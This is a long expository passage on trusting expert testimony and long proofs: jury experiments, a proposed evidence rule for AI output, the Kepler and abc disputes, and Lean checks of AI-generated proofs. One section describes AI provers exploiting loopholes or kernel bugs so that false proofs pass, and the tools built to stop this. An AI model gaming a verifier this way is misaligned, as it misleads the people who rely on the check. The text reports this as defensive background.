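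Cross-examination sometimes helps. In an experiment by Kovera, McAuliff and Kellye Hebert (1999), it did not make mock jurors any better at telling strong research from weak. It worked better in Jacqueline Austin and Kovera's *Cross-Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence* (2015), when the lawyer's questions brought out why the missing control group mattered. But a missing control group was the only flaw that jurors in the 2009 experiment had noticed without help, so such questions may not work for subtler mistakes.

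Opposing experts have been less useful, at least in an experiment by Levett and Kovera (2008). They varied the quality of a defence expert's study and gave some mock jurors testimony from a prosecution expert as well. In one version, the prosecution expert explained what was wrong with the defence expert's methods. Jurors who read testimony from both experts convicted more often, whether the defence expert's study was good or bad. The second expert made them more sceptical of the first but didn't help them see when scepticism was justified. Anyone who hopes that two AI systems can help a human judge by arguing against each other has to show that the judge does better than these jurors did.

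Most of these experiments used short written or recorded trials, but real jurors hear evidence for days and then discuss it. Discussion greatly helped groups with the riddle about Paul and Linda, but there one member could prove the answer to the others. A juror who suspects that a study has a serious flaw may not be able to prove it to the others. The jury results also provide little evidence about cases like that of Griffiths, because judges decide nearly all civil trials in England without a jury.

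### Machine output without an expert

An expert who uses a computer program to form an opinion has to satisfy Rule 702, but a police officer who runs a face through a recognition program and reports a match may not have to, even if he doesn't know how the program works. In a summary on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no American evidence rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

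In August 2025 the rules committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same evidence would count as expert testimony when given by a person. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the committee rewrote the proposal in May 2026. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires fair notice to the other side. It also normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though a court could rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances.

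Under a draft note in Furman's report, judges applying the rule should consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence. But the party offering it could still succeed on the system's track record, by having an expert explain the training and show, from validation studies, that the system seldom makes mistakes.

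A low error rate can be misleading, though. Suppose a recognition program wrongly matches only one stranger in 10,000, and the police compare a photograph with a database of a million people. They should expect about 100 false matches. Even if the program also finds the culprit, each person it matches has only about a 1% chance of being the culprit, unless other evidence singles that person out. Most judges in Gatowski's survey did not understand error rates, and such a judge could take "wrong once in 10,000" to mean that the match was almost certainly right.

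Supporters of a rule argue that a party should not escape the test for experts by leaving the expert out. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, among others, consider the problem urgent, especially in criminal cases. A few commenters saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, the phrase would cover a computer printout. Others objected to borrowing the test for human experts. In *Evidence Rules Hearing* (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026), one critic argued that judges should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit models and algorithms. But with separate tests, the standard for the same output would depend on whether an expert presented it.

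Bellin would instead extend the rule against hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them. AI statements would then be inadmissible unless they fell within an exception. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which nobody can do with a program. This seems a good reason to exclude more machine output, but a weaker reason to exempt it from the hearsay rule. TUI could have asked Pennington about the meal in town, but an officer who only pressed a button can't say why the program matched one face rather than another.

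As of late 2026, Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May not to publish its new draft for comment and to consult technology experts in the autumn first. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* records that the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study in June. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, an October symposium was to consider whether the rule was necessary at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule would need more than three years to take effect.

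## The Kepler and abc conjectures: long proofs that referees could not settle

A mathematical proof can give every reason for its conclusion and still be too long for referees to check. In August 1998, Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture that combined hundreds of pages of argument with three sets of computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and gave up without certifying it. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, posted in 2012, is also very long, but the dispute is mainly over a single step.

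### Twelve referees and a pile of cannonballs

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls some of the failed proofs that came before his own. Around 1990 the Berkeley professor Wu-Yi Hsiang claimed a proof, and Hales published explicit counterexamples to his work. After a heated debate, other mathematicians sided with Hales.

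Hales's proof starts by reducing the problem from infinitely many balls to one ball and its close neighbours. In a later version of the proof, the claim about neighbours is easy to state. Take balls of radius 1, so that the centres of two touching balls are 2 apart. A neighbour whose centre is at distance *t* counts as

(2.52 − *t*) / 0.52,

which is 1 if the balls touch and 0 at a distance of 2.52. Hales had to show that the neighbours within that distance never add up to more than 12. In the grocer's pyramid, 12 balls touch the central one, so the total is exactly 12. Thirteen neighbours can fit only if some of them stand back, and the formula then requires an average distance of at least 2.04.

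Computer programs did the rest. One listed every pattern that the neighbours in a counterexample could form, another showed that no real arrangement of balls fits any of these patterns, and a third checked nearly a thousand inequalities that the argument needed.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of 12 referees. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) quotes the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias, who wrote that the referees checked many specific assertions in detail and found them essentially correct every time. This strongly convinced them that the approach was right, but people could not reliably check every step of such a proof. Many accounts put the referees' confidence at 99%.

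Checking a sample in this way gives good evidence for the approach but much weaker evidence that every detail is right. If 3% of all the assertions were wrong and the referees had checked 100 at random, they would still have had about a 5% chance of finding no mistakes. Among a thousand inequalities, that error rate would mean 30 wrong ones.

The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales submitted it, although the referees had not fully certified it. The editors of the *Annals* also adopted a policy that referees of computer-assisted proofs might not check the computer part line by line, but would examine how the authors had tried to prevent errors. A reader who relies on such a review partly trusts the authors' working habits, much as a judge may trust a laboratory that follows good procedures.

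### Does a proof have to be open to survey?

Philosophers had already argued about this kind of trust over the four colour theorem, which is that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of regions and argued that every map contains one of them. A computer spent more than a thousand hours showing that none of these arrangements can occur in the smallest map that needs five colours, because a still smaller map would then need five too. So no such map exists, and four colours are always enough.

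In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, meaning read and check all of it. He imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, who proves many theorems in the usual way and then starts announcing results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. His colleagues trust him so much that they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same logical form. Without calling the theorem doubtful, he concluded that mathematicians knew it partly by experiment, and that accepting the proof had changed what they meant by "proof".

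Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that surveyability isn't part of what a proof is. On this view, a new way of checking proofs doesn't change the concept of proof, just as the telescope didn't change the concept of a star. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that ordinary proofs already depend on experience wherever they contain a calculation, since the reader has to trust that whoever did it made no mistake. Even the people who checked Cole's factors of 2^67 − 1 on the blackboard had to trust their own multiplication.

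These are good replies to the claim that computers brought something wholly new into mathematics. But Tymoczko was right that the reader of a computer-assisted proof takes more on trust, and Simon's colleagues would be wise to ask how anyone could catch him in a mistake. Mistakes in a computation are easier to catch than Simon's, because other people can write and run their own programs.

The part of the four colour proof that people were meant to check by hand also had problems. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found a mistake in the section that Appel and Haken had done by hand, and they later corrected it. Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to read the whole proof in the 1990s and soon gave up. They reported that the hand-checkable part was extraordinarily complicated, and that as far as they knew nobody had verified all of it. They found it easier to build a new proof, with 633 arrangements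 and independent programs. In 2005 Georges Gonthier produced a formal proof that covers both the argument and the computation.

### Flyspeck

Hales, frustrated by the delay, decided to bypass the referees in the same way. In January 2003 he announced a project named Flyspeck, after the initials of "formal proof of Kepler". Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did most of the work and finished in 2014, after about 20 person-years and half a million lines of code.

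They mainly used HOL Light, a *proof assistant* (software that checks formal proofs). Every deduction has to pass through a core of a few hundred lines of code, with ten basic rules of inference and three axioms. Many experts have examined this core. A mistake elsewhere in the software may stop someone from finishing a proof, but it shouldn't let a false theorem through. Hales and colleagues think HOL Light is extremely unlikely to accept a false theorem unless a user deliberately hacks it.

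A reader who trusts the core still has to check that the formal statement means what Kepler meant. The team kept it short for this reason. A packing is a set of points, the centres of the balls, with every two at least 2 apart. The theorem is that for every packing there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* of at least 1, the number of centres within distance *r* of the origin is at most

π*r*^3/√18 + *cr*^2.

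A container of radius *r* has *r*^3 times the volume of one ball, so dividing the number of balls by *r*^3 gives the share of the container that they fill. This share is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*, and the last term approaches zero as the container grows. Anyone with some undergraduate mathematics can follow this, but Hales needed a whole book to describe the proof.

The computation was too large for a single run, so the team split the proof into parts. In HOL Light they proved that the conjecture follows from two assumptions, that the list of possible patterns is complete and that the thousand or so inequalities hold. They proved the first assumption in another proof assistant, Isabelle, and the second in separate runs that took about 5,000 processor-hours. Because the parts were checked separately, a person rather than a program has to confirm that they fit together. Three groups, including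 an anonymous referee, have run all the parts, and Mark Adams also rechecked the main one with a third program.

Flyspeck proved the theorem but did not certify the proof that the referees had read. Hales rewrote the argument during the project, and from 2007 he used a simpler way of dividing up space. He took it from Christian Marchal, who had appeared to claim a proof of the conjecture but backed away when others found his calculations incomplete. Because the argument had changed, Hales and colleagues say that they cannot vouch for the original text or its programs. They corrected hundreds of small errors during the work. The most significant was in the most technically difficult part of the original argument, and *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) corrects it. The referees were therefore right to believe in the approach without certifying the details.

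### A thousand steps

Even a careful author will make mistakes in a long enough proof. Suppose that each of 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of containing an error that nobody has noticed, and that the errors are independent. The probability that every step is sound is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

If each step of a proof independently has a one in 1,000 chance of containing an error, a proof of 10,000 steps has less than a one in 20,000 chance of being free of errors. For a proof of 1,000 steps to be free of errors nine times out of ten, the chance of an error at each step would have to be about one in 9,500.

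Mathematicians don't find that most of their long theorems are false, and one reason is that they can repair most mistakes. Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a famous example. As Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, recounts, checkers found an error in it, and Wiles needed the help of his former student Richard Taylor to complete a valid proof, which appeared in 1995. If mathematicians can repair 95% of errors, the chance of a fatal one at each step falls to 0.005%, and a proof of 1,000 steps survives with probability

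0.99995^1000 ≈ 0.95.

Flyspeck suggests that the share of repairable errors may be higher still. If the team corrected 300 errors, say, and each had a 1% chance of being fatal, there was only about a 5% chance that none would be fatal. However, formalisers are more likely to take on theorems they already have good reason to believe, and a project that ran into a fatal error might never have become famous.

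A second, independent proof also makes a result more credible. If two proofs each have a 5% chance of a fatal error, and the errors are independent, both will contain one only once in 400 times. Mathematicians also test a theorem whenever they use it, because a false one will sooner or later contradict something they know. A flawed proof may still have a true conclusion. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it 11 years later. Nobody could repair the proof, but Heawood used Kempe's method to show that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken later built on it to prove the theorem.

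Errors can survive for a long time if a result is hard to test. *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), by the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky, describes a theorem that he and Mikhail Kapranov published in the early 1990s. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that the theorem could not be true, but did not identify the mistake in their proof. Voevodsky and Kapranov had considered a similar criticism and thought it didn't apply. Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until 2013, when he realised that Simpson was right. He thought that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. By 2013 he had been working with proof assistants for several years, partly because he worried about such mistakes.

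### How mathematicians read a proof

Studies of mathematicians at work support Voevodsky's account. Mathematicians interviewed by Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos (2011) said they read some proofs line by line, but also relied on other mathematicians having already read a proof. For *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Weber watched eight mathematicians judge whether purported proofs were valid. When a step wasn't obvious, they sometimes constructed a rigorous argument for it and sometimes reasoned informally or tried examples.

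Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they read short purported proofs. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often than the students, probably to work out what justified each step. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features of the text. The mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether even a short proof was valid.

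Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, followed this up by asking 109 research mathematicians about a single argument from undergraduate calculus. It uses the rule that, for any *k* except −1,

∫ *x*^*k* d*x* = (*x*^(*k*+1) − 1)/(*k* + 1) + constant.

As *k* approaches −1, the fraction on the right approaches the natural logarithm of *x*. The conclusion that the integral of 1/*x* is ln *x* is true, but the argument assumes without proof that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit. That isn't always so, though a standard theorem can show that it is in this case.

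The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether the proof was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who had accepted it did not change their minds when the researchers showed them a reason others gave for rejecting it. They had probably understood the objection and thought the gap too small to matter. In the riddle about Paul and Linda, one good argument usually settled the question within a group. These mathematicians disagreed about how much an author may leave out, and adding steps to the proof could not settle that.

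Such disagreement may be less common than this result suggests. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one but largely agreed about typical proofs. Those who disagreed knew that many of their colleagues might not share their view.

Mathematicians' judgment of a proof can also depend on who they think wrote it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments and judged identical ones differently depending on whether a fellow mathematician or a student had supposedly written them. This can be reasonable when an argument has a gap, because a professional who omits a step can probably supply it, while a student may not know that it is missing. But it also makes readers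 more likely to overlook a gap when the author is famous, as Voevodsky described.

None of these studies can measure how often mathematicians accept invalid proofs, because there is no agreement on which borderline proofs are invalid. Their main lesson for long research proofs is that a referee's approval depends partly on how large a gap she will tolerate and how far she trusts the author to fill it.

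### One step in the abc proof

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers with *a* + *b* = *c* and no common factor. Multiply together the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*, using each prime only once, and call the result *R*. Usually *R* is larger than *c*, but there are exceptions, such as

2 + 3^10 × 109 = 23^5.

Here *c* is 6,436,343 and *R* is only 2 × 3 × 109 × 23 = 15,042. According to the conjecture, such exceptions are rare in the sense that, for any exponent greater than 1, even 1.001, only finitely many sums have *c* larger than *R* raised to that exponent.

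This would have large consequences in number theory. For example, suppose someone proved that *c* is always less than *R*^2. If *x*^*n* + *y*^*n* = *z*^*n*, then *R* is at most *xyz*, which is less than *z*^3, so *z*^*n* would be less than *z*^6, which is impossible when *n* is 6 or more. This would give a two-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent from 6 upwards.

In August 2012 Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers totalling more than 500 pages. In them he developed what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, and claimed to deduce the abc conjecture from it. Few people could follow the papers. A workshop at Oxford in 2015 brought together many experts in related fields, but did not lead to a breakthrough.

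The part that critics dispute is the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simplified picture of the strategy. It involves a quantity *h*, the height, which measures the size of the numbers in an equation. He takes two copies of a number system and joins them by matching each number in one copy with its *N*th power in the other. This respects multiplication, since (2 × 3)^2 = 2^2 × 3^2, but not addition, since (2 + 3)^2 is not 2^2 + 3^2. Taking *N*th powers multiplies the height by *N*. The theory is supposed to show that the height nevertheless changes by no more than some limited error *C*, so that

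*Nh* ≤ *h* + *C*, and therefore *h* ≤ *C*/(*N* − 1).

A limit on the height is what Mochizuki needs to reach the conjecture.

Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal later that year, and Jakob Stix spent a week with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018. Their subsequent report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, argues that the separate copies are unnecessary, because one can identify them with each other and lose nothing. Doing this consistently removes the factor *N* from the comparison and leaves, in effect, *h* ≤ *h* + *C*, which is true of every number and so puts no limit on *h*. On this view, the error is like forgetting the units in "100 centimetres make one metre" and concluding that 100 equals 1. Scholze also appealed to one of Mochizuki's own theorems, which shows that certain curves can be fully recovered from associated groups of symmetries, so replacing a curve with its group, as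 IUT does, should neither lose information nor create new freedom.

Mochizuki answered that Scholze and Stix had simplified the theory into something he never proposed. In *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory* (2021), he calls such critics the "redundant copies school". He holds that the copies must stay distinct because the argument depends on describing both at once from the data they share, so merging them removes what makes it work. His tone did not help settle the dispute. *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof*, a blog post from the time, quotes him accusing the two of "profound ignorance" of material that advanced undergraduates learn.

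The four papers appeared in 2021 in a journal published by Mochizuki's own institute. He was its chief editor, but other editors handled the papers and the review took more than seven years. In a review for a database of mathematical literature, Scholze wrote that the argument for Corollary 3.12 was not a proof. According to *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, only a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham still believed it by then.

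A journal's acceptance of a proof is normally useful testimony for outsiders, but it counts for less when other experts have pointed to a specific gap and the referees' answer to them is not public. The number of sceptics is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them relied on Scholze and Stix without studying the papers closely. As Goldman warned about second opinions, these sceptics add little to the original two.

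Kirti Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, arguing that Scholze and Stix are wrong and that Mochizuki's proof is also incomplete. He holds that many distinct versions of the number systems do exist, but that Mochizuki did not give a usable way to exhibit them. Joshi's own theory is meant to supply one. Mochizuki and Scholze had both rejected earlier parts of this work.

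### Trying to formalise a disputed step

In December 2020 Scholze challenged users of Lean, another proof assistant, to check one of his own theorems, and said he worried that nobody else had read the proof closely. He explained that he had sometimes persuaded people with wrong arguments, and that one of his proofs had satisfied some top mathematicians before a fatal mistake came to light. A team led by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz finished the formal proof in July 2022, confirming the theorem.

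That success led Fumiharu Kato to attempt the same for IUT. His project, called LANA, began full-scale work in September 2024 and stayed secret until 31 March 2026. Its core members include Commelin, Topaz and Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's who took on the job of explaining the theory to the others. ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) contains statements from all of them. Topaz said that the team kept meeting the same obstacle, which they could now describe precisely enough to write in Lean but could not get past. Hoshi regretted that many members still felt there was an insurmountable wall between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12.

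Another member, Kiran Kedlaya, partly supported Mochizuki's side. He had concluded from talking to experts that the inconsistency reported by Scholze and Stix came from a miscommunication, and he considered the proof's status unresolved. If he is right, their report does not refute the theory, but Mochizuki still has to show why the corollary follows.

ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarises the project's interim report of July 2026. Many project members still found the papers' derivation unclear, in particular why two calculations of the same quantity must agree and how to match one of several possible outputs of a procedure with the data that went into it. The project has not decided whether this is a real gap or a limit of its own understanding.

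The failure to convince these members is evidence against the proof, though not conclusive. Hoshi had the knowledge, the motivation and more than a year, and his listeners were unusually capable and had chosen to study the theory. If the step is as simple as Mochizuki says, more of them should have understood it. But a correct argument can still fail to convince such listeners if it depends on concepts that take many years to absorb, and Mochizuki maintains that seriously understanding the proof requires studying all four papers in detail.

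Mochizuki is also writing Lean code with his own group. He divides the work into five stages, starting with the disputed step, and in April 2026 he was still early in the first stage. He considers the logic simple and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it without misinterpretation. He reports that a preliminary version has already cleared up the misunderstandings of mathematicians who know Lean well, but he has not released the code.

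That version covers only the last part of the step. It starts from a statement that Mochizuki calls "3.11.5", which does not appear in the original papers and already includes some of what the corollary's proof had to establish. Lean can confirm that the corollary follows from this statement, but a critic will want to know whether the statement follows from Theorem 3.11. Flyspeck also proved its main theorem from assumptions, but each was a precise claim about patterns or inequalities, and the team later proved them all. Someone has to settle what Mochizuki's assumptions mean before they can be written in Lean, and much of the dispute is about their meaning.

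On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude, announced that he and Claude had also proved the abc conjecture. *C'est énorme pour la théorie des nombres* (Lausson, 2026) reports that he released 41 files, none of which contained a proof, so other mathematicians had no proof to check. A published proof would settle the conjecture, but it would not show whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11 unless it used Mochizuki's theory.

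## Machine-checked proofs of 2026: the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes

Thomas Hales and his colleagues spent about 20 person-years on their formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. AI generated it in 11 days, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

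People had already read and accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the formal version only confirmed what they knew. By contrast, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude was released only as code, on 20 November 2026. Other mathematicians confirmed it the next day, long before anyone could have read it.

### How Lean checks a proof

Both proofs are in Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors.

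In Lean, a proof is an object that has to fit its statement. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that every whole number has some property is a procedure that takes a number and returns a proof that this number has it. A small program called the *kernel* checks that each part of the object fits.

People rarely write these objects by hand. A person or an AI gives short commands, such as one to simplify both sides of an equation, and other parts of Lean build the object from them. Only this small core has to be trustworthy, because it checks the finished object, as in the software that checked the Kepler proof. A formal proof is therefore a certificate, like Cole's factors of 2^67 − 1, though it may be far longer.

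The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the reader had in mind. The manual also puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as "malicious" code that tries to trick the user. This is sensible even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because an AI that keeps trying until Lean accepts something may find a loophole before it finds a proof.

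### Four questions about a Lean proof

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how to interpret such proofs in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog that appeared eight days before the Riemann proof. He suggests asking four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
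3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker?

Software can answer the last three, but the first needs someone who understands both Lean and the mathematics. Buzzard gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the statement is false.

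Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so Lean would accept a very short proof of the theorem.

Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needed over 10,000 lines of definitions that were not yet in Mathlib when Buzzard wrote. The company Axiom had recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

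He considers the proof by far the best evidence that these definitions are right. If one of them described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a real group, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. This is a good argument, but it works only against mistakes that make the theorem false, not against a definition so broad that it covers every group.

The code may also prove a different theorem from the one in the accompanying paper. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader told only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

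The second question is simpler, though answering it can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### How comparator answers the last two

A program called comparator answers the third question and much of the fourth. The checker writes a *challenge* file that states the theorem and has a placeholder where the proof should be. The prover supplies a *solution* file that states the same theorem and proves it. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the program then does the following:

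1. It builds each file in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, so that code in the solution cannot tamper with the challenge.
2. It exports each file to a format that other programs can read without running the original code.
3. It checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files.
4. It checks that the proof relies only on axioms that the checker has allowed.
5. It runs the whole solution through the kernel.

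Comparing the definitions stops a prover from presenting a proof of something else as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Without this comparison, a solution could redefine the zeta function as one that is never zero, and the theorem would look right but be trivial. Checking the axioms stops a prover from assuming the theorem. Checkers normally allow three standard axioms, one of which lets a proof pick an element from any collection that has at least one.

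Even so, the checker has to write a good challenge. Suppose she asks the prover to fill in an answer, "true" or "false", and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to it. The prover could fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so the manual says that someone must also look at any answer the prover was free to choose.

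All of this relies on the kernel, which is why the fourth question matters. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that users had long guarded against kernel bugs by running a proof through several independently written checkers, because a bug in one was unlikely to be in the others. During 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a false disproof of a famous conjecture that passed both the official kernel and a slightly outdated version of a second checker, nanoda, because each had a separate bug. Developers have since fixed both bugs.

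Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof. A bug in that kernel could do harm here only if it had let through a false proof about con-leche and con-leche then also accepted a false theorem, so the check is less circular than it looks. Bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program are a more realistic worry. To guard against them, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and prove that the translation follows the same procedure.

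### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The zeta function of a number *s* greater than 1 is

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to all complex numbers except 1, and the points where it equals zero contain detailed information about the prime numbers. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given number stays as close as possible to its expected value.

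Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. It says that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It uses *n* + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. It excludes 1 because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives ζ(1) an arbitrary value. Number theorists can check the statement in a few minutes if they trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which David Loeffler and Michael Stoll described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The statement also came before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to suit themselves.

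Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note, as Maier (2026) recounts in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. There was no paper because, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The code fills 175,187 files. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take one person about 16 years.

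Over the following day, volunteers worked through Buzzard's four questions. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the results:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had already carefully vetted Mathlib's statement.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code, and they all got the same exported proof.
- The volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools, one of them comparator, confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement.
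- Lean's kernel, con-leche, its Rust translation and several checkers by other people all accepted the exported proof.

Claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong. Suppose that only one in 10,000 is right. If a referee accepted every right proof and one wrong proof in 100, a claim that passed would have only about a 1% chance of being right. But if the machine checks let through only one wrong proof in ten million, a claim that passes has a 99.9% chance of being right. These figures are illustrative, but they show why mathematicians could accept a proof within a day when they would normally be suspicious of such a claim for years.

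Claude wrote both the proof and con-leche, so the two could share a blind spot. But nanoda and Lean's own kernel, both written by people, accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and published the scripts so that others could repeat them. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), he reports that nanoda checked all 1,484,729 declarations that the results depend on and found no errors. Most people will never run the scripts and must rely on the testimony of the many people who ran the checks separately, but anyone with a large enough computer can check it.

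The release also proves a more general hypothesis about Dirichlet *L*-functions, a family of functions similar to zeta that help to count, for example, the primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The communities' announcement covers only the original hypothesis, while Rubinstein's checks cover all five theorems in the release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that Alpöge's release supplied its own statements about these functions, so they need more careful reading than Mathlib's. These statements cover only zeros with a real part greater than 0. Some Dirichlet *L*-functions have zeros with a real part of exactly 0, so writing "at least 0" would have made the claim false and, like the faulty version of Fermat's theorem, impossible to prove.

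On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000. At ten seconds a line, the compact edition would take less than a month to read, though not necessarily to understand. Rubinstein's check took five hours, and all six kernels accepted the proof. Most of the original proof's length evidently had little to do with the theorem's difficulty.

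### A human proof on the same day

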